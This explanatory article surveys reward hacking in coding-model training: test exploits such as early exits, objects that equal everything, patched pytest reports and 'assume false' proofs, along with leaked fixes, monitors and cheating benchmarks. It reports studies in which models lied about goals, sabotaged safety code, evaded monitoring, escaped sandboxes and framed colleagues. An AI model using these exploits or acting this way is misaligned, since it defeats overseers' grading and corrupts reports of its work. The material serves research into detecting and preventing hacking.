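The grader can fix the flaw in the schematic program by running the model's answer before defining its own tests, so that the official `run_tests` replaces the model's version. This requires only a small reordering of the code, needs no monitor, and never penalizes an honest answer. The model trained without the loophole shows the effect of such a repair, with a hacking rate of about 0 per cent and better coding performance than before training.

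Renaming the function would not be enough if the prompt still included the new name. The 79 per cent hacking rate comes from tests whose function names, such as `verify_answer`, differed from the one used in training, and the model replaced those functions too. Changing the order would still allow other hacks. For example, an answer could return an object that counts as equal to everything, which would pass every assertion comparing it with an expected output. A stricter grader runs the answer in a separate process, accepts only plain values back, and compares them where the model's code cannot interfere.

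Developers can't repair a flaw they don't know about. EleutherAI could supply a secure grader alongside its 26 kinds of exploitable ones because it had added the flaws on purpose. Developers may also lack an exact test for what they want. Wong and colleagues include a medical chat task in which a faulty reward gives half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In practice, such a reward might come from a biased judge, so developers would have no line of code to correct.

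Another task, writing short biographies, allows a direct comparison between repairing a reward and monitoring it. The faulty reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent facts.

| Training | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| none | 23% |
| faulty reward | 11% |
| faulty reward with the best judge | 32% |
| repaired reward | 49% |

The best judge stopped what Wong and colleagues count as hacking. But the model trained with it was much less accurate than one trained on the repaired reward, even though the run with the judge also used easier biographies.

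Studies disagree on how well monitoring can substitute for fixing the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which also trains Qwen3-4B on a task where the model can replace the tests, reports that its best methods matched the performance of training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method in their 2026 experiments fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. Their conclusion is more convincing for monitors built without knowledge of the hack, since those failed across ten runs.

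*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a KL penalty on the prompt text only, which keeps the model's word-by-word predictions there close to the reference model's. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it leaves the model's answers free to change. The method needs neither a monitor nor a repaired grader. On three tasks, it kept hacking below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

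## Anthropic's training runs on environments with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues studied whether a small model learns to hack and how to stop the hacking. Two Anthropic experiments examined what else a model learns when it learns to hack, using environments (sets of tasks with a grader) from the company's own training runs. In the 2025 experiment, a model that learned to game tests also began to lie about its goals and sabotage code. In the 2026 experiment, a model trained on many more flawed environments misbehaved mainly on tasks that appeared to be graded.

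### Three exploits that work on any task

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) used programming tasks whose graders had three known flaws. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) built the same three flaws into tasks for open models.

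An early exit works on graders that run the tests as a separate program and check only its exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero means success, and a failed assertion produces a nonzero code. If the submitted leap-year function ends the whole program with code zero before any assertion runs, the grader records a pass.

Another exploit, returning an object that equals everything, works because Python lets a class define its own rule for `==`. If `is_leap` returns an object whose rule always gives True, `assert is_leap(1900) == False` passes. The stricter `assert is_leap(1900) is False` would fail, because `is` ignores that rule and checks whether both sides are the same object.

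The last exploit targets pytest, a common program for running Python tests. Pytest automatically loads `conftest.py`, a file where projects normally keep set-up code. Code in this file can also change a test's recorded result after the test runs. The assertions fail, but the grader receives a report that lists every test as passed.

| Exploit | What happens to the assertions | What misleads the grader | Possible repair |
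|---|---|---|---|
| early exit | they never run | the success code | require a result for every test |
| object equal to everything | they run and hold | the altered comparison | accept only plain values |
| configuration file | they run and fail | the altered report | restore the official files before grading |

Hidden tests catch most hard-coded answers, but they don't stop these exploits, which work on any input and, like the edited test in Countdown-Code, on every task with the same flaw. The fixes make grading somewhat less flexible. A grader that accepts only plain values cannot easily score a task that asks for a new class, and one that restores the configuration files would undo any legitimate change to them.

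### From gaming tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. In one version of the experiment, they trained it further on synthetic documents that described the hacks and were written to resemble ordinary web text, and in another they described the hacks in the prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 and knew to be vulnerable.

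Telling the model about the hacks made it more likely to try them, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would find them on its own. Its purpose was to show what happens after a model learns them.

At about the point in training when the model learned to hack, its scores rose on all six of the study's tests for misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against its developers' intentions. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one response in which the model stated in its private reasoning that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then worked out a harmless-sounding lie. The model also cooperated with imaginary criminals. When given coding work on the safety study itself, it tried to sabotage the work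 in 12 per cent of attempts, for instance by writing a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

The training did not reward any of this behavior. Researchers call this kind of spread from one bad behavior to others "emergent misalignment", a term that comes from an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

### The penalty and the other countermeasures

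In a comparison run, MacDiarmid and colleagues penalized the hacks, and the misalignment scores stayed flat. Training in these coding environments was therefore not enough to make misalignment spread. The synthetic documents were not enough either, since the team found that they had not raised the scores before reinforcement learning began.

This is stronger support for penalties than the results on Qwen3-4B, but the conditions were also easier. The researchers had told the model about the hacks, so they knew what a detector had to find. A developer who does not know the hacks would face the monitor errors described in the previous section. The effect of a penalty also depends on what the monitor examines. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that penalizing a model for reasoning flagged as hacking can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to hack.

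The other countermeasures were meant to stop the hacking from spreading, not to remove it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward, worked only partly when it used ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as a programming agent. Safety training on more varied situations was effective.

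Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack during training, reduced final misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model hacked in over 99 per cent of cases. When prompts strictly forbade hacking, the model still learned to hack and ended up more misaligned than with the permissive prompts. This suggests that misalignment spreads less because of the exploit itself than because the model learns to do something it takes to be forbidden.

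As with Qwen3-4B, though, a model that hacks with permission gets little practice solving the tasks. An effective penalty or a repaired grader addresses both the hack and its spread.

### Attempts to reproduce the spread

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them. Most of the models learned to hack, but their other misconduct varied. These are the results for the two Olmo models after training on synthetic documents, with two runs for each. In the colleague scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. In the monitor scenario, it can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that detects misalignment.

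| Model | Average over six tests | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Framing a colleague contributes 10.8 (65/6) of the 12.8 points in the highest average, and two of the six tests contribute nothing. As a control, Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the hacks disabled, the closest match in their study to Anthropic's penalty run. The 32B model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence is weaker for the 7B model, because its control also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Their scoring counted only clearly malicious or strategic conduct, a stricter standard than Anthropic's, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

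They also found, unexpectedly, that in their prompted runs, models trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then submitted a hack, whereas models trained without the penalty more often reasoned openly about the hack. The penalty may keep the reasoning close to that of an ordinary attempt while the reward changes only the answer. A model that behaves this way would be hard to catch with a monitor that reads its reasoning, though the comparison rests on a few runs. The models trained with the penalty also showed less misalignment on the other tests.

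Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found clearer differences in misalignment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 contest problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by exiting early or hard-coding the expected outputs. The models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those trained on a patched version of the environment did not. However, if the patched version kept the wrong tests, no attempt could pass, and the control models would have learned very little. Models trained with inoculation prompting are a better comparison because they did learn to hack, yet their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never had.

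The two reproductions disagree on inoculation. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompts, and the runs with inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment on the colleague and monitor scenarios. This is weak evidence against the method, because there was only one run per prompt and the KL penalty seems to reduce the spread anyway. Jose and Stastny used five runs per condition.

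Their main question was whether synthetic documents could give the same protection in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then approved of hacking in interviews and debates, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that all four runs with them would score higher than all five without.

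These documents raised misalignment in the monitor scenario even before reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues saw a similar rise in two of their four models from documents that only described the hacks. Experiments that use documents to teach the exploits may therefore exaggerate the effect of hacking alone. But the spread also occurred in Jose and Stastny's runs without documents, so it does not require them.

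### Training on eighty flawed environments

The 2025 study focused on three exploits. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 real environments with many kinds of flaws. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), each environment had either been hacked by a model in at least one real training run or been found hackable in a quality review.

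The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. The researchers placed it in simulations based partly on real incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of the software platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (the closed-off system it was meant to stay in) and attacked simulated infrastructure belonging to Anthropic and to third parties. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

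Anthropic ran the security simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree, so the flawed environments seem to have caused most of the difference. However, a language model generated the results of every action in these simulations, which makes them weaker evidence of what the model would do to real systems. The training mix was also extreme, since every environment in it was chosen for its flaws.

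The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the model did no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests without hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet when someone urged it to "go rogue". But it would do such things when the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

### Why the misconduct stayed narrower

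The 2025 model lied about its goals when a person asked about them, with no score at stake, while the 2026 model misbehaved to get a score. In both experiments, though, the model's behavior depended on context. After chat-based safety training, the 2025 model behaved well in chat and badly in agentic work. For the 2026 model, the deciding factor was the presence of a grader, and adding one to an ordinary harmful request could lead the model to misbehave.

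*Astral Codex Ten* suggests that the model may regard hacking a grader as serving a good cause, passing its training, and so has no reason to see itself as a villain. This fits the inoculation results and the work on insecure code, in which models did not become broadly immoral if the user wanted the code for a security class. But a model that merely considered hacking an accepted part of training would have no reason to give bioweapons advice to please a grader.

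The variety of the environments may explain more. A model that can pass every task with the same early exit needs to learn only that exit. Eighty environments with different flaws have little in common except a score, so training across all of them reinforces attention to the grader and willingness to do what it rewards. This tendency would have no effect where nothing appears to be graded. The two Anthropic studies cannot settle whether variety is the cause, because they also differ in their starting models and in how the models came to know the hacks. Training the same model once on three flaws and once on eighty could test this.

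Another possible explanation is that the 2026 model had a more settled character before it learned to hack. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) partly tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it on hackable coding environments. For comparison, they trained the original GPT-OSS 20B only on the coding environments.

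The original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on contest problems whose tests contradicted the task. The character-trained models also learned to hack, but they did so about half as often as the original model on tasks unlike the training environments, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful". Egregious misalignment stayed near zero in all the models, including the original, so the added character training cannot be the reason.

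OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS as an assistant before releasing it, which might explain the result. In the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, the larger GPT-OSS 120B likewise became barely more misaligned in the prompted runs. But Llama 3.3 70B had also been trained as an assistant, and hacking made it broadly misaligned, so assistant training is not a reliable safeguard.

Khursheed and colleagues also tried to counteract the hacking during training by devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution and rewarding answers that followed it. The models hacked as much as before, so rewarding honest answers about gaming a metric did not offset the separate reward for doing so in code. On repository tasks, monitors also caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

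If a coding agent misbehaves only on graded tasks, that is only partly reassuring. Programming projects normally contain tests, and an agent fixing a bug can usually see whether they pass, so much of its ordinary work may look graded. A safety evaluation made up of plain conversations would miss the problem, because the 2026 model behaved normally in such conversations.

### Keeping flawed environments out of training

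In its production training, Anthropic responded mainly by finding and repairing the environments with loopholes. In February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to raise a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers, much as a model that writes tests can raise its reward by adding more and more assertions. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier version of the model.

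By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it again. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for reward hacks, impossible tasks or faulty configuration. Some flaws remained, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

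Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations, but its later investigation found only limited support for this. One of the models had kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic could not trace this to a single cause in training. Similar reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. The models' willingness to cause harm to finish a task is closer to what the 80 flawed environments produced, but the search for a cause in the training data focused on the reasoning that explained away evidence.

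## Repository tasks from which the answer can be copied

Many environments for training coding agents come from the history of real software projects. The agent gets an old version of a project with a known bug and earns a reward if its repair passes the project's tests. But the project's developers have already fixed the bug, so an agent that finds their fix can copy it and pass every test.

Hidden tests don't catch a copied fix, because it works on all inputs. For the same reason, copying doesn't quite fit the first section's criterion that a hack has a low true reward. A developer who just wants the bug gone might be happy with a copy. In training, though, the intended task is to work out a repair, and rewarding copies teaches the model to look for existing fixes, which new bugs don't have.

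### Building a task from a merged fix

Most open-source projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores every saved version (a commit). Contributors propose changes in pull requests, and the maintainers merge the ones they accept. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a program that turns merged changes into tasks:

1. It takes a pull request linked to an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent's instruction comes from this text.
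2. It separates the merged change into the fix and the tests, and holds both back.
3. It restores the project to its state before the fix, inside a container with the software the project needs.
4. It writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail, which serves as the reward.
5. It checks the script. With the tests added, the old version must fail and the version with the fix must pass.

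Suppose a project's `is_leap` checks only divisibility by 4, and a merged change adds the century rules along with tests on 1900 and 2000. The old version fails on 1900 and the new version passes both tests, so the task is valid. If the developers had tested only 1900, the task would still be valid, but a repair that omits the 400-year rule would also earn the reward.

### Where the answer can leak

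The easiest way to restore the old state is to copy the whole repository and move it back to the commit before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this does not delete the later commits. They stay in Git's storage until a clean-up removes them, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones. The copy may also keep branches that lead directly to later commits.

An agent with network access can find the fix on the project's public website. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a language model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max. In 57 per cent of them, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it searched the version history for the answer.

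Agents can also copy answers from stray files. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that agents had found the solution to a security challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

The model may also remember the fix from its training data. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of such exploits, counts acting on a remembered fix as cheating and looks for it in the model's written reasoning. Gui counts it as honest work because the model already had the knowledge when the task began. Cleaning the environment cannot remove a remembered fix, so a developer who wants to rule out remembered fixes must use bugs that were fixed after the model's training data ends.

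### Loose tests and stolen answers

*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes two ways a rollout can earn an undeserved reward. In a passive error, the tests check too little and accept a wrong patch from an agent that was trying to solve the task. In active exploitation, the agent looks for leaked information, such as the original fix. Better tests can correct passive errors, but detecting a copied fix requires examining how the agent arrived at it.

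The Qwen team built a language-model agent to reduce passive errors. This judge explores each task's environment and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Some instructions referred to private chat discussions, and some tests required a spelling mistake from the original fix. On tasks labelled by people, the judge with access to the reference fix had an F1 score of 91 per cent for clarity and 81 per cent for the match between instruction and tests. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

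Faulty tasks can also encourage models to actively exploit the reward. If a test requires a spelling mistake that the instruction doesn't mention, an honest repair will almost always fail, while a copy of the original fix will pass. GRPO then gives the copy a large advantage. The Qwen team found that low-quality tasks were much more common among the tasks its model never solved.

### What the agents did during training

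To close the obvious leaks, the team had already removed commits made after the pull request from the version history and turned off the network for tasks that did not need it. It then used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in rollouts by Qwen-Turbo, one of its models.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of these rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| all rollouts | – | 60.0% |
| fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
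| searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two behaviours that involve finding a finished answer have above-average pass rates. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that cleaning the environments reduced the payoff from the other five. That is plausible for history searches, since the fix was no longer there. But the table mixes easy and hard tasks, and agents tend to cheat when they are stuck. Some invented numbers show how a trick can help on every task and still have a below-average pass rate:

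| Task | Honest attempts | Passed | Attempts with the trick | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 90 | 80% | 10 | 90% |
| hard | 50 | 10% | 50 | 40% |
| both | 140 | 55% | 60 | 48% |

GRPO would reinforce the trick on both tasks because it does better within each one. Pass rates for each task would show whether the cleaned environments still rewarded tampering.

### A monitor for the agent's actions

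Cleaning the environments did not stop agents from looking for finished answers, so the team added a monitor to training. It records each rollout's commands, network access, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. A match incurs a penalty. Periodically, a language-model agent reviews recent rollouts, mainly those that matched a pattern or passed the tests. If it finds a new trick that recurs, it adds the trick to the list.

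The next table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A flagged pass is a rollout that passes the tests but matches a suspicious pattern.

| Benchmark | Unflagged passes, no monitor | Unflagged passes, monitor | Flagged passes, no monitor | Flagged passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
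| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The ordinary benchmark score, which counts both flagged and unflagged passes, fell from an average of 68.8 to 61.1 per cent with the monitor. A developer looking only at this score would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. But the 20-point rise in unflagged passes overstates the gain in skill, because flagged passes count as failures and the model trained without the monitor could probably have solved some of those tasks honestly.

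The monitor that penalized hacks during training also counted them afterwards, so a trick missing from its list would be counted as a legitimate pass. Wong and colleagues found that a model can learn to evade a monitor during training. This monitor may be harder to evade because it tracks actions, and an agent has to open a fix before it can copy it. Running both models with no network and a cleaned repository history would make the comparison depend less on the monitor.

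### Auditing the tests

Even with every leak closed, wrong patches may pass the tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this is possible on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. For each task, a language model acting as attacker received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

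Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the real fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counts as hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the real fix on at least one input. One such patch, for the web framework Django, set certain security variables only for the exact file names used in the test.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Differs on an input described in the issue |
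|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The share depends on both the attacker and the tests. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The attacker saw the tests and was asked to cheat, so these figures show what the tests allow, not how often a model in training would exploit them.

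When the attacker did not see the fix, 31 per cent of its passing "exploits" were the real fix. The model may have memorised it, or the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, did not check for this and reported 28.6 per cent of tasks as hackable. Three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable had accepted only the real fix.

The June version also reported that extra tests written by a language model had repaired 9 of 11 tasks. That count relied on another language model to judge whether a new test blocked the exploit. Rajan ran the tests from one set of repairs and confirmed only one of the seven that the judge had accepted. In a later run, 65 of 105 new tests failed on the real fix, so adding them to the grader would have denied correct patches their reward.

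Rajan now accepts a new test only if the real fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This works more often than the early results suggest. The audit found 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests among the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 290 now have a verified test that rejects them. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

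In a first sample of 873 of these attempts, all with patches that did not match the real fix, language models judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. The share was lower on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, where 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were confirmed as wrong. Attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. Both counts are lower bounds. *TestJack*, an audit that used different models and a looser rule for confirming errors, rejected 43.5 per cent of passing attempts on the same benchmark.

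Repairing tests by hand takes a lot of work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### Recognising a hack from the transcript

An audit of this kind can't find copied answers. That requires reading the transcripts, and when there are thousands of rollouts, a language model usually reads them. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well models do this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding sessions. 249 are honest, and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and software engineers checked them.

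The best detector, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it read one transcript at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. By Deshpande and colleagues' own definition, the second figure is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts, although they describe it as the share of hacks detected. On the full set of transcripts, a detector that never raised a false alarm would score 45 per cent by finding about one hack in eight, and 63 per cent by finding about one in three. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when reading single transcripts but missed most hacks, and its score rose by 34 points when it could compare ten.

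Comparing transcripts suits GRPO, which already samples rollouts in groups. But comparison worked better when most transcripts in a group were honest, so it would become less reliable as more rollouts use a hack. TRACE's groups also only approximate GRPO's, because their transcripts are separate invented scenarios, not repeated attempts at one task.

Detectors were good at naming hacks that change the tests but poor at naming hacks that depend on context, including information leakage, the category closest to copying a fix. They also tended to treat a hack as acceptable if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did. The Qwen team's monitor has an easier task because it looks for specific actions rather than for hacks in general.

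### Looking for an answer that is not there

Agents rewarded in training for finding leaked fixes may keep searching for them after the leaks are gone. Gui tested nine current models on 20 hard tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with three runs per task. The agents worked in a container without network access and could read files but not change them. Gui had removed all later commits from the version history, so there was no fix to find.

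Nearly every model looked for a copy of the answer anyway. Agents usually tried to solve the problem first and began to search when they got stuck. They looked for later commits, then for deleted ones in Git's internal storage, and finally for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests elsewhere in the file system. Some recognised from the set-up that they were in a benchmark and kept searching. More models generally searched on the harder tasks, and none did on two of the easier ones.

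Gui concludes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. Several findings support this. Different models used similar sequences of specialised commands when given the same tools and instructions, and one model's reasoning included the point that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and reset it to an earlier state. In the Qwen team's experiment, the share of successes that relied on shortcuts grew when there was no monitor, which shows that such training can have this effect.

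But Gui had no access to the models' training and could not compare models trained with and without leaks. There are other explanations for the searching. Models could have learned from text about programming that programmers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug. The agents also could not edit or test anything, which left them little to do but read when they were stuck. Some of the behaviour Gui classed as most severe, such as listing installed libraries, can be ordinary work on a build problem, as Gui acknowledges for one task. Researchers could find out whether training on leaky tasks causes the searching by training one model on those tasks and another on the same tasks with the leaks closed, then testing both in a sealed container.

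Claude Opus 4.8 almost never tried to find the answer, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's audit contradicts this, since the same model, in its Max setting, looked up the fix in more than half of its attempts. Unlike Gui's agents, Cursor's had web access, so a model that does not search a sealed container may still copy an answer that is easy to reach.

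### How often released models cheat

Two organisations publish cheating rates for current models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in September. The tracker figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The CheatBench figures come from Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), which covered the launch, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, which reports the index at a later date.

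| Developer | Gray Swan | CheatBench at launch | CheatBench later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 48.2% (Astra) | – |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) | – | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
| Meta | – | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) | 78% (Grok) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | – | 75% (Gemini) |

OpenAI's two rates, 0.8 and 48.2 per cent, differ partly because they come from different models, with GPT-6.2 Astra being the later version. Opus 5.5 is the only model clearly named in both tests, and its two rates are much closer together.

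The tests also measure different things. Each CheatBench task gives the agent access to a ready-made answer without expressly forbidding its use. In one case, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found another agent's designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and then opened the file. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios cover a wider range of misconduct, including tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent can avoid all of these kinds of misconduct and still copy an answer that it has not been told to avoid.

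An average also depends on the mix of tasks. At CheatBench's launch, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of game tasks and 100 per cent of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. According to *CheatBench* (2026), task framing, the agent's permissions, the grader's behaviour and the choice of harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) also influence the results. The index has changed since the launch. No model then had a cheating rate below 48.2 per cent, and 24tv.ua lists Muse Spark 1.3 among those tested, but its later rate is 39 per cent.

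Clear rules do not eliminate cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated at least sometimes when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of cases. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

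## Proof checkers in place of tests

A test covers only the inputs that someone chose, whereas a proof checker tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, for every permitted input. A function that returns `year == 2024` would fail if the specification states the full leap-year rule. But a model can still earn the reward with a proof that establishes nothing.

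### A short proof in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. This method computes the percentage of entries in an array that equal a given key:

```dafny
method Percentage(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (p: int)
  requires a.Length > 0                                // precondition
  ensures p == 100 * multiset(a[..])[key] / a.Length   // postcondition
{
  var n, i := 0, 0;
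  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant n == multiset(a[..i])[key]               // loop invariants
  {
    if a[i] == key { n := n + 1; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert a[..i] == a[..];                              // helps the checker
  p := 100 * n / a.Length;
}
```

Callers must meet the precondition, which here requires a non-empty array and so rules out a division by zero. If they do, the postcondition must hold when the method returns. The expression `multiset(a[..])[key]` is the number of times the key occurs in the whole array, and `a[..i]` is the first i entries.

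The checker cannot try arrays of every length, so it needs loop invariants, which are statements that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The second invariant is that n equals the number of times the key appears in the first i entries. When the loop ends, i equals the array's length, so n is the count for the whole array. The checker may fail to infer that `a[..i]` is then equal to `a[..]`, and the assertion supplies this step. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a run on a similar method in which the model had the right invariants but completed the proof only after adding this assertion.

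### Two ways to prove nothing

Python evaluates an assertion when the program runs. Dafny must prove it in advance for all inputs, and can then use it in the rest of the proof. An assumption, written `assume`, skips the proof, and the checker takes the statement on trust. Extra assertions therefore cannot make a Dafny proof less reliable, but a single assumption can make it worthless, because in logic everything follows from a false statement. Dafny accepts both of these methods:

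```dafny
method IsLeap1(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap == (year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
{
  leap := true;
  assume false;
}

method IsLeap2(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures true
{
  leap := true;
}
```

The first has the right specification but an empty proof, while the second has a valid proof of an empty specification, much like code that passes a permissive test. The precondition `requires false` also makes any postcondition provable, but no caller could satisfy that precondition.

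### An audit that overrules the checker

Ma and colleagues closed the second route by fixing the specification in advance. Their model had to write the program and the proof, or only the proof, and could submit several versions. An audit compares the specification in each submission with the original, clause by clause. It also searches for unsound constructs, which make the checker accept something without proof, such as assumptions, axioms, lemmas with no proof and directives that exclude code from checking. It allows any that the task's author wrote. The score is:

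```
score = weighted share of proof obligations met
        − 1 if the specification has changed
        − 3 if the model added an unsound construct
        + 2 if the program verifies and passes both checks
```

A proof obligation is a statement the checker has to prove, such as that a postcondition holds or that an array index stays in range.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof, passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
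| honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| verifies with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| no submission | −1.5 |
| unsound construct | −2 or less |

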